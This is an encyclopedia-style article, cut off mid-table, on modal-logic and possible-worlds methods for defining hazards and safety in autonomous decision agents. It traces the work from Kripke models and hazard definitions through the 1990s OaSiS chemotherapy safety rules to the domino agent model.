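# Possible-worlds approaches to safety and hazard management in autonomous decision-making agents

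## Possible worlds, modal operators and hazards

Possible-worlds approaches to safety use modal logic to describe what an autonomous agent might bring about and to judge whether it may act. A model lists the ways the world is or could become, and specifies which of these an action can lead to, which the agent believes possible, and which the rules permit. Since the early 1990s, logicians and AI researchers have used such models to define when an action is safe, what an agent must know before acting, and what it ought to do when every option carries some hazard. They first applied the models to programs that gave advice on cancer treatment, and by 2026 they were using them to check agents built on language models.

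Modal logic is the study of reasoning with "necessarily" and "possibly", and with expressions that behave like them, such as "it will always be the case that", "she knows that" and "it is obligatory that". The idea that necessity is truth in all possible worlds goes back at least to Leibniz, but Saul Kripke, Jaakko Hintikka and others built an exact theory of meaning on it only in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* sets out this theory, which treats "necessarily" and "possibly" as quantifiers meaning "in every world" and "in some world".

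Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are and whether any besides our own exist, but safety work does not require resolving this dispute. In this work, a world is a state in a model, complete only with respect to the statements the modeller chose to include. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists situations, stages of a process, states of information and bare points in a graph among the things a "world" may stand for.

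### Models and operators

A Kripke model M = (W, R, V) consists of a non-empty set of worlds W, an accessibility relation R and a valuation V. wRv means that world v is an alternative to world w. The valuation specifies the worlds at which each basic statement is true. In a diagram, dots represent the worlds and arrows between them represent R.

"Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. The operators □ (necessarily) and ◇ (possibly) depend on what lies at the other end of the arrows:

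- □p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.
- ◇p is true at w if and only if p is true at some world v such that wRv.

Either operator can define the other, since ◇p amounts to ¬□¬p: something is possible when its opposite is not necessary.

A delivery robot about to cross a road can be modelled with three worlds, *kerb*, *road* and *door*. Arrows show the possible next steps, and they run from *kerb* to *road* and *door*, and from *road* to *door*. Let h be the statement that the robot is blocking traffic, which is true only at *road*. At *kerb*, ◇h is true and □¬h is false because one arrow leads to *road*, and □h is false because the other leads to *door*. But □(h ∨ ¬h) is true, so it can be certain that one of two things will happen while neither is certain. At *road*, the only arrow leads to *door*, so □¬h is true and the robot will not be blocking traffic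 after its next step.

The formula □p requires p to hold at every accessible world. No arrow leaves *door*, so no accessible world can violate this requirement, and both □¬h and □h are true there. This matters for safety because an action that the agent cannot carry out would pass any test of the form "no outcome contains the hazard". In the robot's case, adding an arrow from *door* to itself (the robot stays where it is) fixes the model and makes □h false there. Then □◇¬h is true at *kerb*, which means that however the crossing goes, a further step can still reach a world without the hazard.

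A computer can carry out the same evaluation on large finite models. The time it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the formula.

### One operator, several readings

In the robot model, an arrow meant "this may come next". If we give the arrows another meaning, □ expresses a different notion, even though its truth condition stays the same.

| What wRv means | What □p then means | Usual conditions on R |
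|---|---|---|
| v is a possible result of doing action a at w | p holds however a turns out | none, or serial if the agent can always do a |
| v fits everything the agent knows at w | the agent knows that p | reflexive, transitive, Euclidean |
| v fits everything the agent believes at w | the agent believes that p | serial, transitive, Euclidean |
| v meets the standards in force at w | p is obligatory | serial |

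The reading for actions comes from dynamic logic, which computer scientists designed to describe how programs run. Each action has its own relation and therefore its own operators. [a]p means that p holds after every possible execution of a, and ⟨a⟩p means that p holds after at least one. Operators can stack, so [a][b]p means that p holds after every possible execution of a followed by b.

Each condition in the right-hand column is a property of the arrows and supports an axiom, which is a formula that holds at every world of every model with that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* has a longer list of these axioms, but safety work mostly needs four.

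| Condition | What it requires of the arrows | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | wRw for every w | □p → p |
| Serial | every w has some v with wRv | □p → ◇p |
| Transitive | if wRv and vRu, then wRu | □p → □□p |
| Euclidean | if wRv and wRu, then vRu | ◇p → □◇p |

If a world w is accessible from itself and p holds at every world accessible from w, then p holds at w, so the reflexive axiom, □p → p, is true there. Conversely, suppose w is not accessible from itself, and let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then □p is true at w but p is false there, so the axiom fails. For the Euclidean axiom, ◇p → □◇p, suppose ◇p is true at w because p holds at some accessible world u. Let v be any world accessible from w. By the Euclidean condition, u is accessible from v, so ◇p is true at v. Since v was arbitrary, □◇p is true at w.

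Applied to knowledge, reflexivity means that whatever an agent knows is true. Transitivity means that an agent who knows p also knows that it knows p. The Euclidean condition means that an agent who does not know p knows that it does not. This last assumption is optimistic for a machine that must decide whether to order another test before acting, because it guarantees that the machine always knows what information it lacks. Philosophers dispute both introspection principles, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most now take the operator to represent the information an agent has rather than knowledge in the full sense.

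A logic of belief does not assume reflexivity, because beliefs can be false. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) examines an example, the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, and hence that a runaway reaction was impossible. Scientists had once shown that the two did not react, but the composition of the catalyst had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. No world compatible with the operators' beliefs contained a runaway reaction, so the actual world, where one occurred, was not among them.

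The accessibility relation for obligation cannot be reflexive either, or everything that ought to happen would happen. The usual minimum requirement is seriality, which ensures that at least one acceptable world exists, so that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Some philosophers reject even this requirement because they hold that obligations sometimes genuinely conflict.

A single model can include several of these relations. If K means "the agent knows that", then [a]¬h and K[a]¬h are different claims, because an action may avoid the hazard in every outcome without the agent knowing it.

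### Ranking worlds

An accessibility relation only sorts worlds into alternatives and non-alternatives. When degrees are needed, as they often are, a model can rank its worlds. One such ranking orders the worlds compatible with an agent's information by plausibility. The agent then believes p when p is true at all the most plausible of these worlds, and believes p on condition q when p is true at all the most plausible worlds where q holds. An agent can thus believe that a pump is working and also believe, on condition that the alarm sounds, that it is not. This logic closely resembles the one that David Lewis and others developed for "if it were the case that …", which uses similarity between worlds instead of plausibility. The two rankings that matter most for hazards are closeness and normality. Closeness measures how little the actual world would have to change for another world to be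 actual, and normality measures how expected a world is. These rankings can differ, as when a worker leaves a gas valve so that a slight movement would open it. A leak is then close, but in a well-run plant it is still very abnormal.

### Hazard, accident and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, accidents and hazards, which people mix up in everyday speech. ISO's international standard *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An accident is the unplanned event that causes harm, and a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, gives the example of a pavement delivery robot that is going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even when the robot hits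 nobody. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly distinguishes "AI incidents", where harm is actual, from "AI hazards", where it is potential.

Engineers distinguish hazards from accidents because they can control only some of the conditions that lead to an accident. They can do something about the release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant, but they cannot choose the wind direction and may have no say over how near the next city is. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, accordingly defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. The designers must also want the state never to occur, since otherwise "aircraft in flight" would qualify. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, if the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum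 separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. If h stands for the hazard and the arrows for what may happen, the simplest such constraint is □¬h.

Definitions of "hazard" contain modal words, and the choice between "will" and "can" matters. In a 1995 textbook, Leveson required that a hazard, together with other conditions in the environment, lead "inevitably" to an accident. Ladkin (1998) tested this definition on a toy model. Three objects, x, y and z, each pass from property 1 to property 2 to property 3, one change at a time, and all changes possible at a given moment are equally likely. The system consists of x and y, which both start at 1. Its environment is z, which is equally likely to start at 1, 2 or 3. The loss occurs if x, y and z are ever at 1, 2 and 3 respectively, a state written as 123.

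Only two steps lead to the accident state, 123. From 122, the environment can cause the accident by itself when z changes, so "x at 1, y at 2" is a hazard. From 113, the accident requires y to change, but with probability one half x changes instead, and the loss can then never happen. Because an accident is not inevitable even in the worst environment, "x at 1, y at 1" does not meet the definition of a hazard. The step from 113 to 123 is therefore an accident with no hazard before it. Ladkin puts the chance of loss at about a third, and by the model's probabilities roughly four-fifths of the losses come through 113. A hazard analysis that followed the 1995 wording exactly would miss most of the danger in this three-part system.

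Leveson's 2026 paper uses a weaker definition, in which a hazardous state is one for which there are conditions under which a loss *can* occur. This replaces necessity with possibility, so the state that Ladkin found missing now counts as hazardous. But the system also starts in that state, so the weaker definition can classify ordinary operation as a hazard. Separating hazards from ordinary states then depends on the further requirement in Leveson and Thomas that a hazard be a state to prevent, which designers apply using their own judgement rather than the structure of the model.

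ISO's standard defines a hazard differently again, as a potential *source* of harm, and calls people's exposure to that source a "hazardous situation". The engineers' sense, in which a hazard is a state of the system, is more convenient for logical models, because a statement describing that state is true or false at each world. Safety engineers already draw diagrams much like Kripke models. *What is System Safety?*, an introductory text, describes the tree of behaviours that may follow from a hazard. If a device's control electronics are damaged, the protective circuits may remain intact and nothing dangerous happens. If residual-current protection is lost, someone may get an electric shock, and if overcurrent protection is lost, a fire may start. If we treat the nodes of the tree as worlds and the branches as arrows between them, ◇ expresses what the damage could lead to.

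### A treatment agent with three options

The following case and its outcomes are invented. A treatment agent, a program that chooses among therapies, is selecting a drug for an infection in a patient who is taking the cancer drug cisplatin. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, and Hayati, Hossainzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Prevention of cisplatin nephrotoxicity*, count simultaneous treatment with aminoglycoside antibiotics among the most important risk factors for such damage. *Assessment of gentamicin and cisplatin-induced kidney damage* notes that gentamicin, an aminoglycoside, can also harm the kidneys by itself. Cancer-treatment software of the early 1990s already had a rule against the combination.

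The agent can give gentamicin, give another antibiotic, or wait. Let w0 be the present, h1 the statement that the patient has kidney damage, and h2 the statement that the infection is uncontrolled. Both are false at w0, where the infection is recent.

| Action | Possible outcome | Kidney damage (h1) | Uncontrolled infection (h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin | w1 | no | no |
| Gentamicin | w2 | yes | no |
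| Other antibiotic | w3 | no | no |
| Other antibiotic | w4 | no | yes |
| Wait | w5 | no | yes |

Kidney damage can be classed as a harm or a hazard, depending on which loss one wants to prevent. It is a harm by ISO's definition. If the loss is the patient's death or permanent kidney failure, then kidney damage and uncontrolled infection are both hazards, because either can lead to that loss. The standard would not settle the choice of drug either way, since it excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure. ISO notes that only a practitioner who knows the patient's state of health or the patient's own opinion can make some of these decisions.

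Each action has its own arrows from w0, with at least one per action, so no formula of the form [a]φ is vacuously true there. Gentamicin clears the infection at both w1 and w2, so [gentamicin]¬h2 is true at w0, but [gentamicin]¬h1 is false because h1 holds at w2. For the other antibiotic, [other]¬h1 is true, but [other]¬h2 is false because h2 holds at w4. Waiting also does not harm the kidneys, so [wait]¬h1 is true, but its only outcome is w5, where h2 holds, so [wait]h2 is also true. An uncontrolled infection is therefore only possible after the other antibiotic but certain after waiting.

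Each action therefore avoids exactly one of the hazards in all its outcomes. An action a avoids both only if [a](¬h1 ∧ ¬h2) is true, which requires both [a]¬h1 and [a]¬h2. Gentamicin does not rule out the kidney hazard, and the other two actions do not rule out the infection hazard. The antibiotics can still avoid both hazards, gentamicin at w1 and the other at w3, so ⟨gentamicin⟩(¬h1 ∧ ¬h2) and ⟨other⟩(¬h1 ∧ ¬h2) are true, but the corresponding formula for waiting is false. The model does not represent w2 as less likely than w1, or w4 as less likely than w3, so any such ranking would have to be added. A rule that permits an action only if none of its outcomes contains either hazard forbids both antibiotics, and it also forbids waiting if it covers inaction.

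## Safety operators in cancer-treatment software, 1990 to 1994

Researchers at two London institutions, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund (ICRF) and Queen Mary and Westfield College, developed the software that already had a rule against combining gentamicin with cisplatin. They wanted programs to reason about safety while running, because inspecting a program beforehand could not show that its advice would be safe. Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, called this the problem of "consequential safety". An expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, can give dangerous advice even when its knowledge and code contain no demonstrable error, because medical knowledge is incomplete and often uncertain.

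### Fox's case for symbolic decisions

John Fox of the ICRF had begun to make this case some years earlier. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) described a growing fear of catastrophic errors by decision software and, worse, of catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. Some critics wanted restrictions on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. Fox asked for programs that could cope with unexpected events, explain their actions afterwards, and be overruled by a skilled supervisor.

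The standard theory of rational choice at the time was expected utility. For each possible outcome o of an action a, it assigns a probability and a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The best action has the highest sum Σ P(o | a) × U(o). Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, accepted that systems based on this theory often perform well when the numbers exist, but argued that in general medicine they often do not. Reference works tend to describe symptoms as "typical" or "common" without giving frequencies. Collecting the statistics can take years because cases of rare conditions accumulate slowly, and figures from one clinic may not hold in another. Utilities are even harder to assign, because a drug may be cheap and painless while surgery succeeds more often, and no agreed scale compares these advantages.

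Fox's more basic complaint was that choosing between options is only one part of making a decision. Someone also has to notice that a decision is needed, work out what kind it is, list the options, and revise all of this when new information arrives. In the expected-utility approach, a human analyst does most of that work before anyone uses the system. A program that follows a patient whose condition keeps changing would have to do it itself. In *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions* (1990), Fox therefore proposed a "symbolic decision procedure", written in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), which included the expected-utility method as a special case.

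Fox and Krause explain how the procedure runs. It starts with a dilemma, meaning a goal that has more than one candidate solution. The program then looks for arguments for and against each candidate. An argument is a proof from general theory and particular data, which the program stores together with its grounds:

Theory ∪ Data ⊢ (Proposition, Grounds)

The program labels each argument with its force, which may be a number or simply "for" or "against". It combines the arguments for each option and checks whether the result justifies a decision. In one example, a young patient has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. Gastric cancer and gastric ulcer could both explain this, so there is a dilemma. The patient's youth counts against both and adds duodenal ulcer as a third candidate. A normal appetite counts against cancer. The program requests an endoscopy and suspends the decision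 until the result arrives. The result is negative, so the program concludes that there is no organic disease and prescribes antacids.

Fox and Krause argue that precise probabilities matter less than people assumed. They cite a 1980 comparison on patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions, in which a program with a full table of probabilities and a program with plain if-then rules were both right about 70% of the time. This is good evidence about average accuracy in diagnosis but weaker evidence about safety, where one rare mistake can outweigh many ordinary successes. Another study they cite, on gynaecology, found that the two kinds of method disagreed only in cases with a rare diagnosis.

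Fox and Krause's simplest way of combining arguments scores an option by the proportion of arguments in its favour, so a treatment with nine small conveniences and one lethal side effect would score 0.9. The designer has to guard against this result, and can do so with arguments about the strength of other arguments or with further tests before the program commits itself, both of which Fox and Krause allow. An explicit safety rule guards against it directly, by excluding an option whatever its score.

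### RED and OaSiS

Researchers worked on such rules in RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), a three-year project with a budget of £1.3 million according to the news site Tech Monitor. The British government paid for it through a programme on safety-critical systems. The ICRF built the cancer application, while Queen Mary and Westfield studied how to represent safety concepts that are not specific to one application, such as "fail-safe". Lloyd's Register planned a tool for assessing ships and nuclear power stations. A law firm, Masons, looked into who would be liable if the advice caused harm.

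The cancer application, OaSiS, gave advice on chemotherapy within clinical trials, each of which follows a protocol, a detailed written plan of treatment. Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994), in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, report that a clinic might use as many as 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each. OaSiS could work with any protocol that someone had put into a suitable form, as could EON, one of a family of systems from Stanford University. Hammond (1994), in *OaSiS*, describes a graphical program written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language.

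Chemotherapy was a natural place to study hazards because the margin between an effective dose and a life-threatening one is often narrow. The drugs suppress the bone marrow, which can leave a patient with too few white cells to fight infection or too few platelets to stop bleeding. Some damage builds up with the total dose, such as the damage bleomycin does to the lungs. Patients had also died after staff injected a wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug into the fluid around the spinal cord. Hammond and colleagues confined their review to software that helps apply protocols. They left out computers that control radiotherapy machines and the risks to staff who handle the drugs.

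### Four generic rules

The team analysed many written protocols and talked to clinicians and pharmacists, then restated what they had learned as general rules with variables for the plan, the actions and the effects. They wanted to separate the reasoning about a hazard from the facts about a particular drug, so that the same rule could apply to many protocols and perhaps outside medicine. Hammond and colleagues describe four of these rules in detail.

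The preventive rule, P, tells the clinician to perform a protective action alongside a dangerous one. It has five conditions:

1. The dangerous action is a necessary part of the plan.
2. It produces some effect.
3. That effect is potentially hazardous.
4. The protective action helps to avoid the effect.
5. The protective action is compatible with the plan.

Suppose a protocol requires methotrexate. The drug suppresses the bone marrow, which exposes the patient to infection. Folinic acid reduces this effect, so the clinician should give it if it is compatible with the rest of the plan. The first condition matters because leaving methotrexate out might be safer if the plan could do without it. The fifth condition rules out remedies that would interfere with the treatment.

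The warning rule, W, applies when an action is a necessary part of the plan and performing it incorrectly has a potentially hazardous effect. For example, staff must infuse the cancer drug piroxantrone slowly because of the risk of major seizures. Since the plan needs the drug, the rule issues a warning instead of forbidding it. A Kripke model would have to treat slow and fast infusion as separate actions, or else seizures would count among the possible outcomes of giving the drug at all. The knowledge base also has to supply the correct procedure for each case. For instance, staff must shake a suspension of medroxyprogesterone thoroughly before use but must never shake GM-CSF.

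Rules P and W add precautions and warnings to a plan, while the other two rules check changes to it. OaSiS would propose a treatment and the clinician could alter it, but the system had to check the alterations and find safer substitutes for unsuitable ones. Rule AE applies when an alteration would aggravate a hazard already in the plan. In the generic version of the rule, Action1 is the proposed addition and Action2 is the treatment already in the plan.

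| Condition of AE | Gentamicin (Action1) and cisplatin (Action2) |
|---|---|
| Action2 is a necessary part of the plan | The protocol requires cisplatin |
| Action2 produces Effect | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys |
| Effect is potentially hazardous | Kidney damage can lead to kidney failure |
| Action1 aggravates Effect or makes it more likely | Gentamicin is also toxic to the kidneys |
| Action1 has an alternative without Effect | Another antibiotic spares the kidneys |

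If all five conditions hold, the clinician should not give gentamicin during cisplatin treatment. The specific rule that Hammond and colleagues derive also covers the period immediately after treatment. The generic rule is limited to "during", so the extra period has to come from knowledge about the drugs.

For the treatment agent in the previous section, AE excludes gentamicin because another antibiotic is available. But no condition in the rule concerns the infection, which the other antibiotic might fail to control. Whether AE gives good advice here depends on which drugs the knowledge base lists as alternatives. If it lists any antibiotic that spares the kidneys, the rule may lead the clinician to choose a drug that does not work. If it lists only alternatives that are effective against this infection, and there are none, the fifth condition fails and AE no longer excludes gentamicin.

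The fourth condition is also hard to express with □ and ◇ alone. The three-option example left out the damage that cisplatin can do by itself. If we include it, kidney damage is possible under every option, and ◇ no longer distinguishes between the antibiotics. Gentamicin is worse because it makes the damage more likely or more severe. A model needs probabilities or a ranking of outcomes to represent this, whereas AE relies on an expert to enter the comparison as a fact.

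The last rule, RE, protects the benefit of a treatment. Under it, the clinician should not perform Action1 during Action2 if Action2 is a necessary part of the plan, Action1 reduces the efficacy of Action2, and Action1 is either unnecessary or has an alternative. For example, aspirin reduces the efficacy of interferon alfa-2a, but indometacin, another painkiller, does not. RE has no separate condition about hazards because any loss of efficacy in cancer treatment can be hazardous.

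Both AE and RE depend on the clinician having an alternative. When two treatments are both necessary and neither has a substitute, the rules produce neither an objection nor a recommendation. That case belongs to the general theory of obligation, which logicians developed further in later decades.

Hammond and colleagues also found material in the protocols that did not fit the four patterns. Some instructions ruled out a reason for changing a treatment. In one protocol source, for example, raised bilirubin in the blood was not a reason to reduce doses of etoposide, although it might look like a warning sign. The team wrote that it was still unclear how best to handle these cases.

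### From Horn clauses to modal operators

The first version of the OaSiS rules used an extended form of Horn clauses, the clauses that make up Prolog programs. A Horn clause has any number of conditions and at most one conclusion, as in "A if B and C". The team applied AE and RE as integrity constraints, which are conditions that a database must always satisfy. Whenever the clinician and the system agreed on a treatment decision, the program checked the updated record against these constraints. If the conditions of AE held, a record with gentamicin added to a course of cisplatin would fail the check.

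Hammond and colleagues considered this a reasonable start but saw two shortcomings. First, their clauses did not capture the order of events. Doctors give taxol before cisplatin, for instance, because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells, but a list of the drugs a patient has received does not show which came first. The constraints also could not show that a precaution came before a hazard or that a corrective measure came after it. Second, protocols constantly refer to what staff must do, may do or have authority to do, and the clauses could not express these ideas.

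The team therefore experimented with a modal language that Subrata Das and Fox had presented in 1993. Its basic vocabulary consists of properties, such as a low white-cell count, and actions, such as giving a drug. Its square brackets contain the name of an operator or an interval of time, whereas those in dynamic logic contain an action.

| Formula | Meaning | Translation into first-order logic, according to Hammond and colleagues |
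|---|---|---|
| [RECO]a | action a can be recommended | yes |
| [SAFE]a | action a is safe | yes |
| [AUTH]a | action a is authorised | yes |
| [PREF](a, b) | action a is preferred to action b | not in general |
| [OBLG]f | action or property f is obligatory | not in general |
| [t1, t2]f | action f takes place, or property f is true, from t1 to t2 | yes |

These operators separate judgements that a simple yes-or-no check would merge. In the antibiotic case, a knowledge base might contain [t1, t2]cisplatin for the course of treatment, ¬[SAFE]gentamicin and [PREF](other, gentamicin). [SAFE]other could be true while [AUTH]other is still false because no doctor has approved the other antibiotic. This separation suits a system whose advice a clinician can change, since the program's recommendation may differ from what someone has authorised.

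The language represents change with possible worlds. Suppose a patient's white-cell count is adequate on Monday and too low after a dose on Tuesday. Adding the second fact to a classical theory that contains the first makes the theory inconsistent, and classical logic has no semantics of its own for replacing one fact with another. Hammond and colleagues instead treat an update as an action that turns one world into another, so the count can be adequate at the present world and too low at the next without contradiction. The accessibility relation connects the present world to the "permissible" worlds, each of which results from performing an action on the present world.

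The word "permissible" is ambiguous here because one relation covers both outcome and permission. In dynamic logic, by contrast, the arrows for an action lead to everything that might result from it, and whether a result is acceptable is judged afterwards. If gentamicin might damage the kidneys, the world with the damage could count as permissible because a permitted action led there, or as impermissible because it contains the damage. On the second interpretation, the relation omits the outcome that makes the drug dangerous, so the drug would pass a test of the form "no accessible world contains the hazard". Hammond and colleagues do not define [SAFE]a in terms of the outcomes of a, so their account does not settle which interpretation applies. In effect, [SAFE] records the result of applying the safety rules, and the worlds describe how the patient's situation changes.

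The last column of the table matters because a program needs a way to compute with the language. For time, safety, recommendation and authorisation, the team had a procedure that removes the operators and moves their information into the terms of ordinary predicates. A formula such as [3, 5]cisplatin could become *given(cisplatin, 3, 5)*, which standard first-order inference could then handle. The complaint about the order of events therefore applied to the first set of Horn clauses, not to first-order logic itself. The modal notation for time was mainly a convenience, and Hammond and colleagues describe the benefit as a simple, uniform formalism.

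They claimed that obligation and preference, by contrast, take the language beyond first-order logic. This is doubtful for obligation if the operator has the truth condition from the previous section. Under that condition, "p is obligatory at w" means that p holds at every world v such that wRv, which is a first-order statement about worlds and arrows, so one could translate the operator by mentioning worlds explicitly. The result need not consist of Horn clauses, however, so the practical difficulty for a Prolog program such as OaSiS would remain.

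### Field results and unforeseen hazards

In 1994 OaSiS was about to undergo a preliminary field evaluation in a cancer clinic. No published results of that evaluation, or of any other use of OaSiS with patients, have turned up. The team's journal paper, *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), analyses safety issues in a prototype. Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt still called the system a prototype in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support* (1996). They mention reports that computers had improved compliance with guidelines and the completeness of trial data, but these reports concern such software in general. It is therefore unknown whether the safety rules prevented any harm, or how often they raised false alarms that doctors would have learned to ignore.

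The 1994 work showed that a detailed review of real protocols could produce safety rules covering many different drugs, and that the team could run at least some of them as checks on treatment decisions. Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt also describe reusing the safety knowledge to help write new trial protocols, with the software generating specific safety clauses semi-automatically. This suited rules that apply before any patient is treated, such as the rule that cytarabine is incompatible with fluorouracil. The 1994 team had worried that such automatic guidance might seem patronising to a highly trained clinician.

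Rules of this kind cover only the hazards that somebody has foreseen. Each of the four rules needs a fact of the form "this action produces that effect" or "this action reduces the efficacy of that one". If the knowledge base lacks the fact, the rule does not apply, and the user sees no warning, just as with a harmless treatment. The psychologist S. Schwartz (1991), in *Book reviews*, raised a similar problem when reviewing the volume that contained Fox's paper. Another contributor had proposed that systems should switch to an emergency mode at signs of stress. Schwartz pointed out that if this means following a prepared plan, someone must already have anticipated the unexpected event.

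The team's answer was the generality of the rules. Hammond and colleagues suggested that other fields could reuse them, and that P, combined with suitable pharmacological knowledge, could generate specific precautions for new protocols. A later European project on cancer-treatment software made a bolder claim in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Its entry describes the "safety axioms" of the 1994 paper as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards.

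With 100 drugs there are 4,950 possible pairs, and no committee is likely to examine them all. AE can still flag a pair that nobody had considered if the knowledge base records which organs each drug can damage, along with a general rule that two drugs toxic to the same organ aggravate each other's effects. A new antibiotic needs only one entry, "toxic to the kidneys", for the rule to apply to it and cisplatin. However, the rules cannot find an unknown effect, such as kidney damage that no trial has yet revealed, or an interaction that does not follow from what each drug does separately. For example, the program could not infer from the toxic effects of taxol and cisplatin alone that the order of the two drugs matters, which researchers had to discover in a trial.

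Fox later accepted much of the objection. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson (2003) wrote that nobody can prove a computer's medical knowledge clinically complete, and that a well-built system working as intended can still give bad advice, for example when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions. They still favored monitoring for hazards during use, including "guardian" functions that could step in when a decision looked inappropriate, but they no longer relied on it alone. For any application with a significant risk to patients, they wanted developers to search systematically for hazards before building it and to document how the design dealt with each one. They also suggested keeping an audit trail and monitoring near misses, to learn from situations the designers had failed to anticipate.

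## Agents that weigh uncertain outcomes, 1995 to 2013

The safety rules of 1994 checked decisions that a clinician and OaSiS had already reached. Over the next few years, some of the same researchers designed a general agent that could make and carry out decisions itself, and they made the safety reasoning part of the agent. In *Decision Making and Plan Management by Autonomous Agents*, Das, Fox and colleagues (1997) described an agent that reacts to events, chooses between rival beliefs as well as between actions, and manages plans. They wrote its knowledge in R2L, a language with constructs for decisions, plans, goals, arguments and commitments. They claimed that its decision model could do more than classical decision theory but was compatible with it under restricted conditions. According to CORDIS, the European project that adopted the 1994 rules as "safety axioms" planned to combine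 them with the group's decision model in software for managing cancer protocols.

Fox and Subrata Das brought this work together in a book, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) summarises its three parts. One develops PROforma, a logic-based language for specifying agents; another discusses safety and hazard management; and the last treats the language and the agent formally. Fox explains that the group was building programs for real patients, so it wanted design tools with formal foundations that could give some guarantee of quality.

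### The domino cycle

The group called its decision model the "domino", because its diagram of six linked nodes resembles the tile. Das, in *Logic of Probabilistic Arguments*, illustrates it with someone who runs into transport disruption on the way to a ball game and has to work out whether the game is still on. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, use medical cases. For the treatment agent with three options, the cycle runs as follows:

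1. **Beliefs.** The agent records that the patient has an infection and is taking cisplatin.
2. **Goals.** Each decision has an "evoking situation". When the agent believes that this situation holds, it raises a goal, here to choose a treatment for the infection.
3. **Candidates.** The agent lists the options: gentamicin, the other antibiotic, and waiting.
4. **Arguments.** General medical rules and the patient's data together produce reasons for and against each candidate. Gentamicin clears the infection, for example, but it can harm the kidneys.
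5. **Commitment.** The agent combines the arguments into an order of preference. A commitment rule specifies when that preference is firm enough to act on.
6. **Plan.** Committing to a drug means adopting a plan, such as a week of doses with regular blood tests.
7. **Action.** The agent carries out each step once its preconditions hold, and the results become new beliefs.

Decisions about what to believe take a shorter route, because the commitment adds a belief instead of a plan. Fox and colleagues describe a patient who is losing weight for no obvious reason. The agent commits to the diagnosis of a gastric ulcer, and this belief raises a new goal, to choose a treatment. An agent with a fixed list of options would miss this link between the two decisions.

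In 2013 Fox and colleagues added monitoring and learning to the cycle and restated it as ten functions. They specified each function's inputs and outputs, but left open whether a program computes it with probabilities, logic or something else. Under their commitment function, the agent should stop looking for information and commit if nothing it could learn would change its preference, or if getting the information would be worse than making a wrong decision.

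### Where hazards enter the cycle

The cycle gives designers several places to deal with a hazard. An abnormal finding can trigger a separate decision about how to explain or treat it. A hazard can also be an argument against a candidate. At the commitment step, Das allows logical conditions as well as numerical ones, so a designer could write a rule that excludes gentamicin during cisplatin treatment however many arguments favour it. The agent also checks preconditions before it acts, so if a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, a dose planned the day before need not go ahead.

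The designer's choice among these places matters because other arguments can outweigh an argument but not a condition on commitment. Fox and colleagues used an argument in their simulation. A cardiology agent, C, suspects a heart attack in an elderly patient with chest pain and compares aspirin with clopidogrel. In the simulation, both drugs relieve pain, prevent clots and are easy to obtain, but aspirin is also cheap, so C prefers it. Because a heart attack is dangerous, C treats this decision as provisional and consults S, a drug-safety agent. S finds in the patient's record that she has gastritis, which aspirin makes worse, and recommends clopidogrel. C asks for the reasons, adds them to its own and changes its preference to clopidogrel.

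S applies a rule much like AE from 1994, but one that produces an argument instead of a prohibition. The simulation adds up pros and cons, so gastritis counts for no more than a low price. On the arguments that Fox and colleagues mention, these two would cancel out and the drugs would tie, though their account omits some details and they warn that the example is not medically realistic. C also consults S only because its own knowledge marks a heart attack as dangerous, so it might never consult S about a danger it did not recognise.

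In 2003, ten years before this simulation was published, Fox and Thomson proposed grading applications by what could go wrong. The highest of their four risk levels covers advice that creates an avoidable hazard, such as recommending a drug unsuitable for the patient. The next covers systems that might overlook a condition needing treatment, and the one below that covers systems that might fail to anticipate a problem. In the domino model, a system can overlook a condition when no evoking situation matches it, because the agent then never constructs an argument about it.

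### Weights on possible worlds

Plain arguments for and against a drug do not show how likely its side effects are, and neither does ◇, which is true whether the hazard occurs at one world in a thousand or at nearly all of them. The usual remedy is to put weights on the worlds. In a finite model, each world w gets a weight μ(w) of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true:

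P(φ) = Σ μ(w), summed over the worlds w where φ is true

If the accessible worlds are exactly those with positive weight, then □φ is true when P(φ) = 1, and ◇φ is true when P(φ) > 0. The modal operators can therefore express whether P(φ) is 0, 1 or somewhere in between, and the weights give its exact value.

In the treatment example, each action needs its own set of weights, since the agent chooses the action and is uncertain only about the outcome. The weights and losses below are invented. A loss is a negative utility, so the best action under the expected-utility rule has the lowest expected loss.

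| Action | Outcome | Weight | Loss | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin | w1: neither hazard | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
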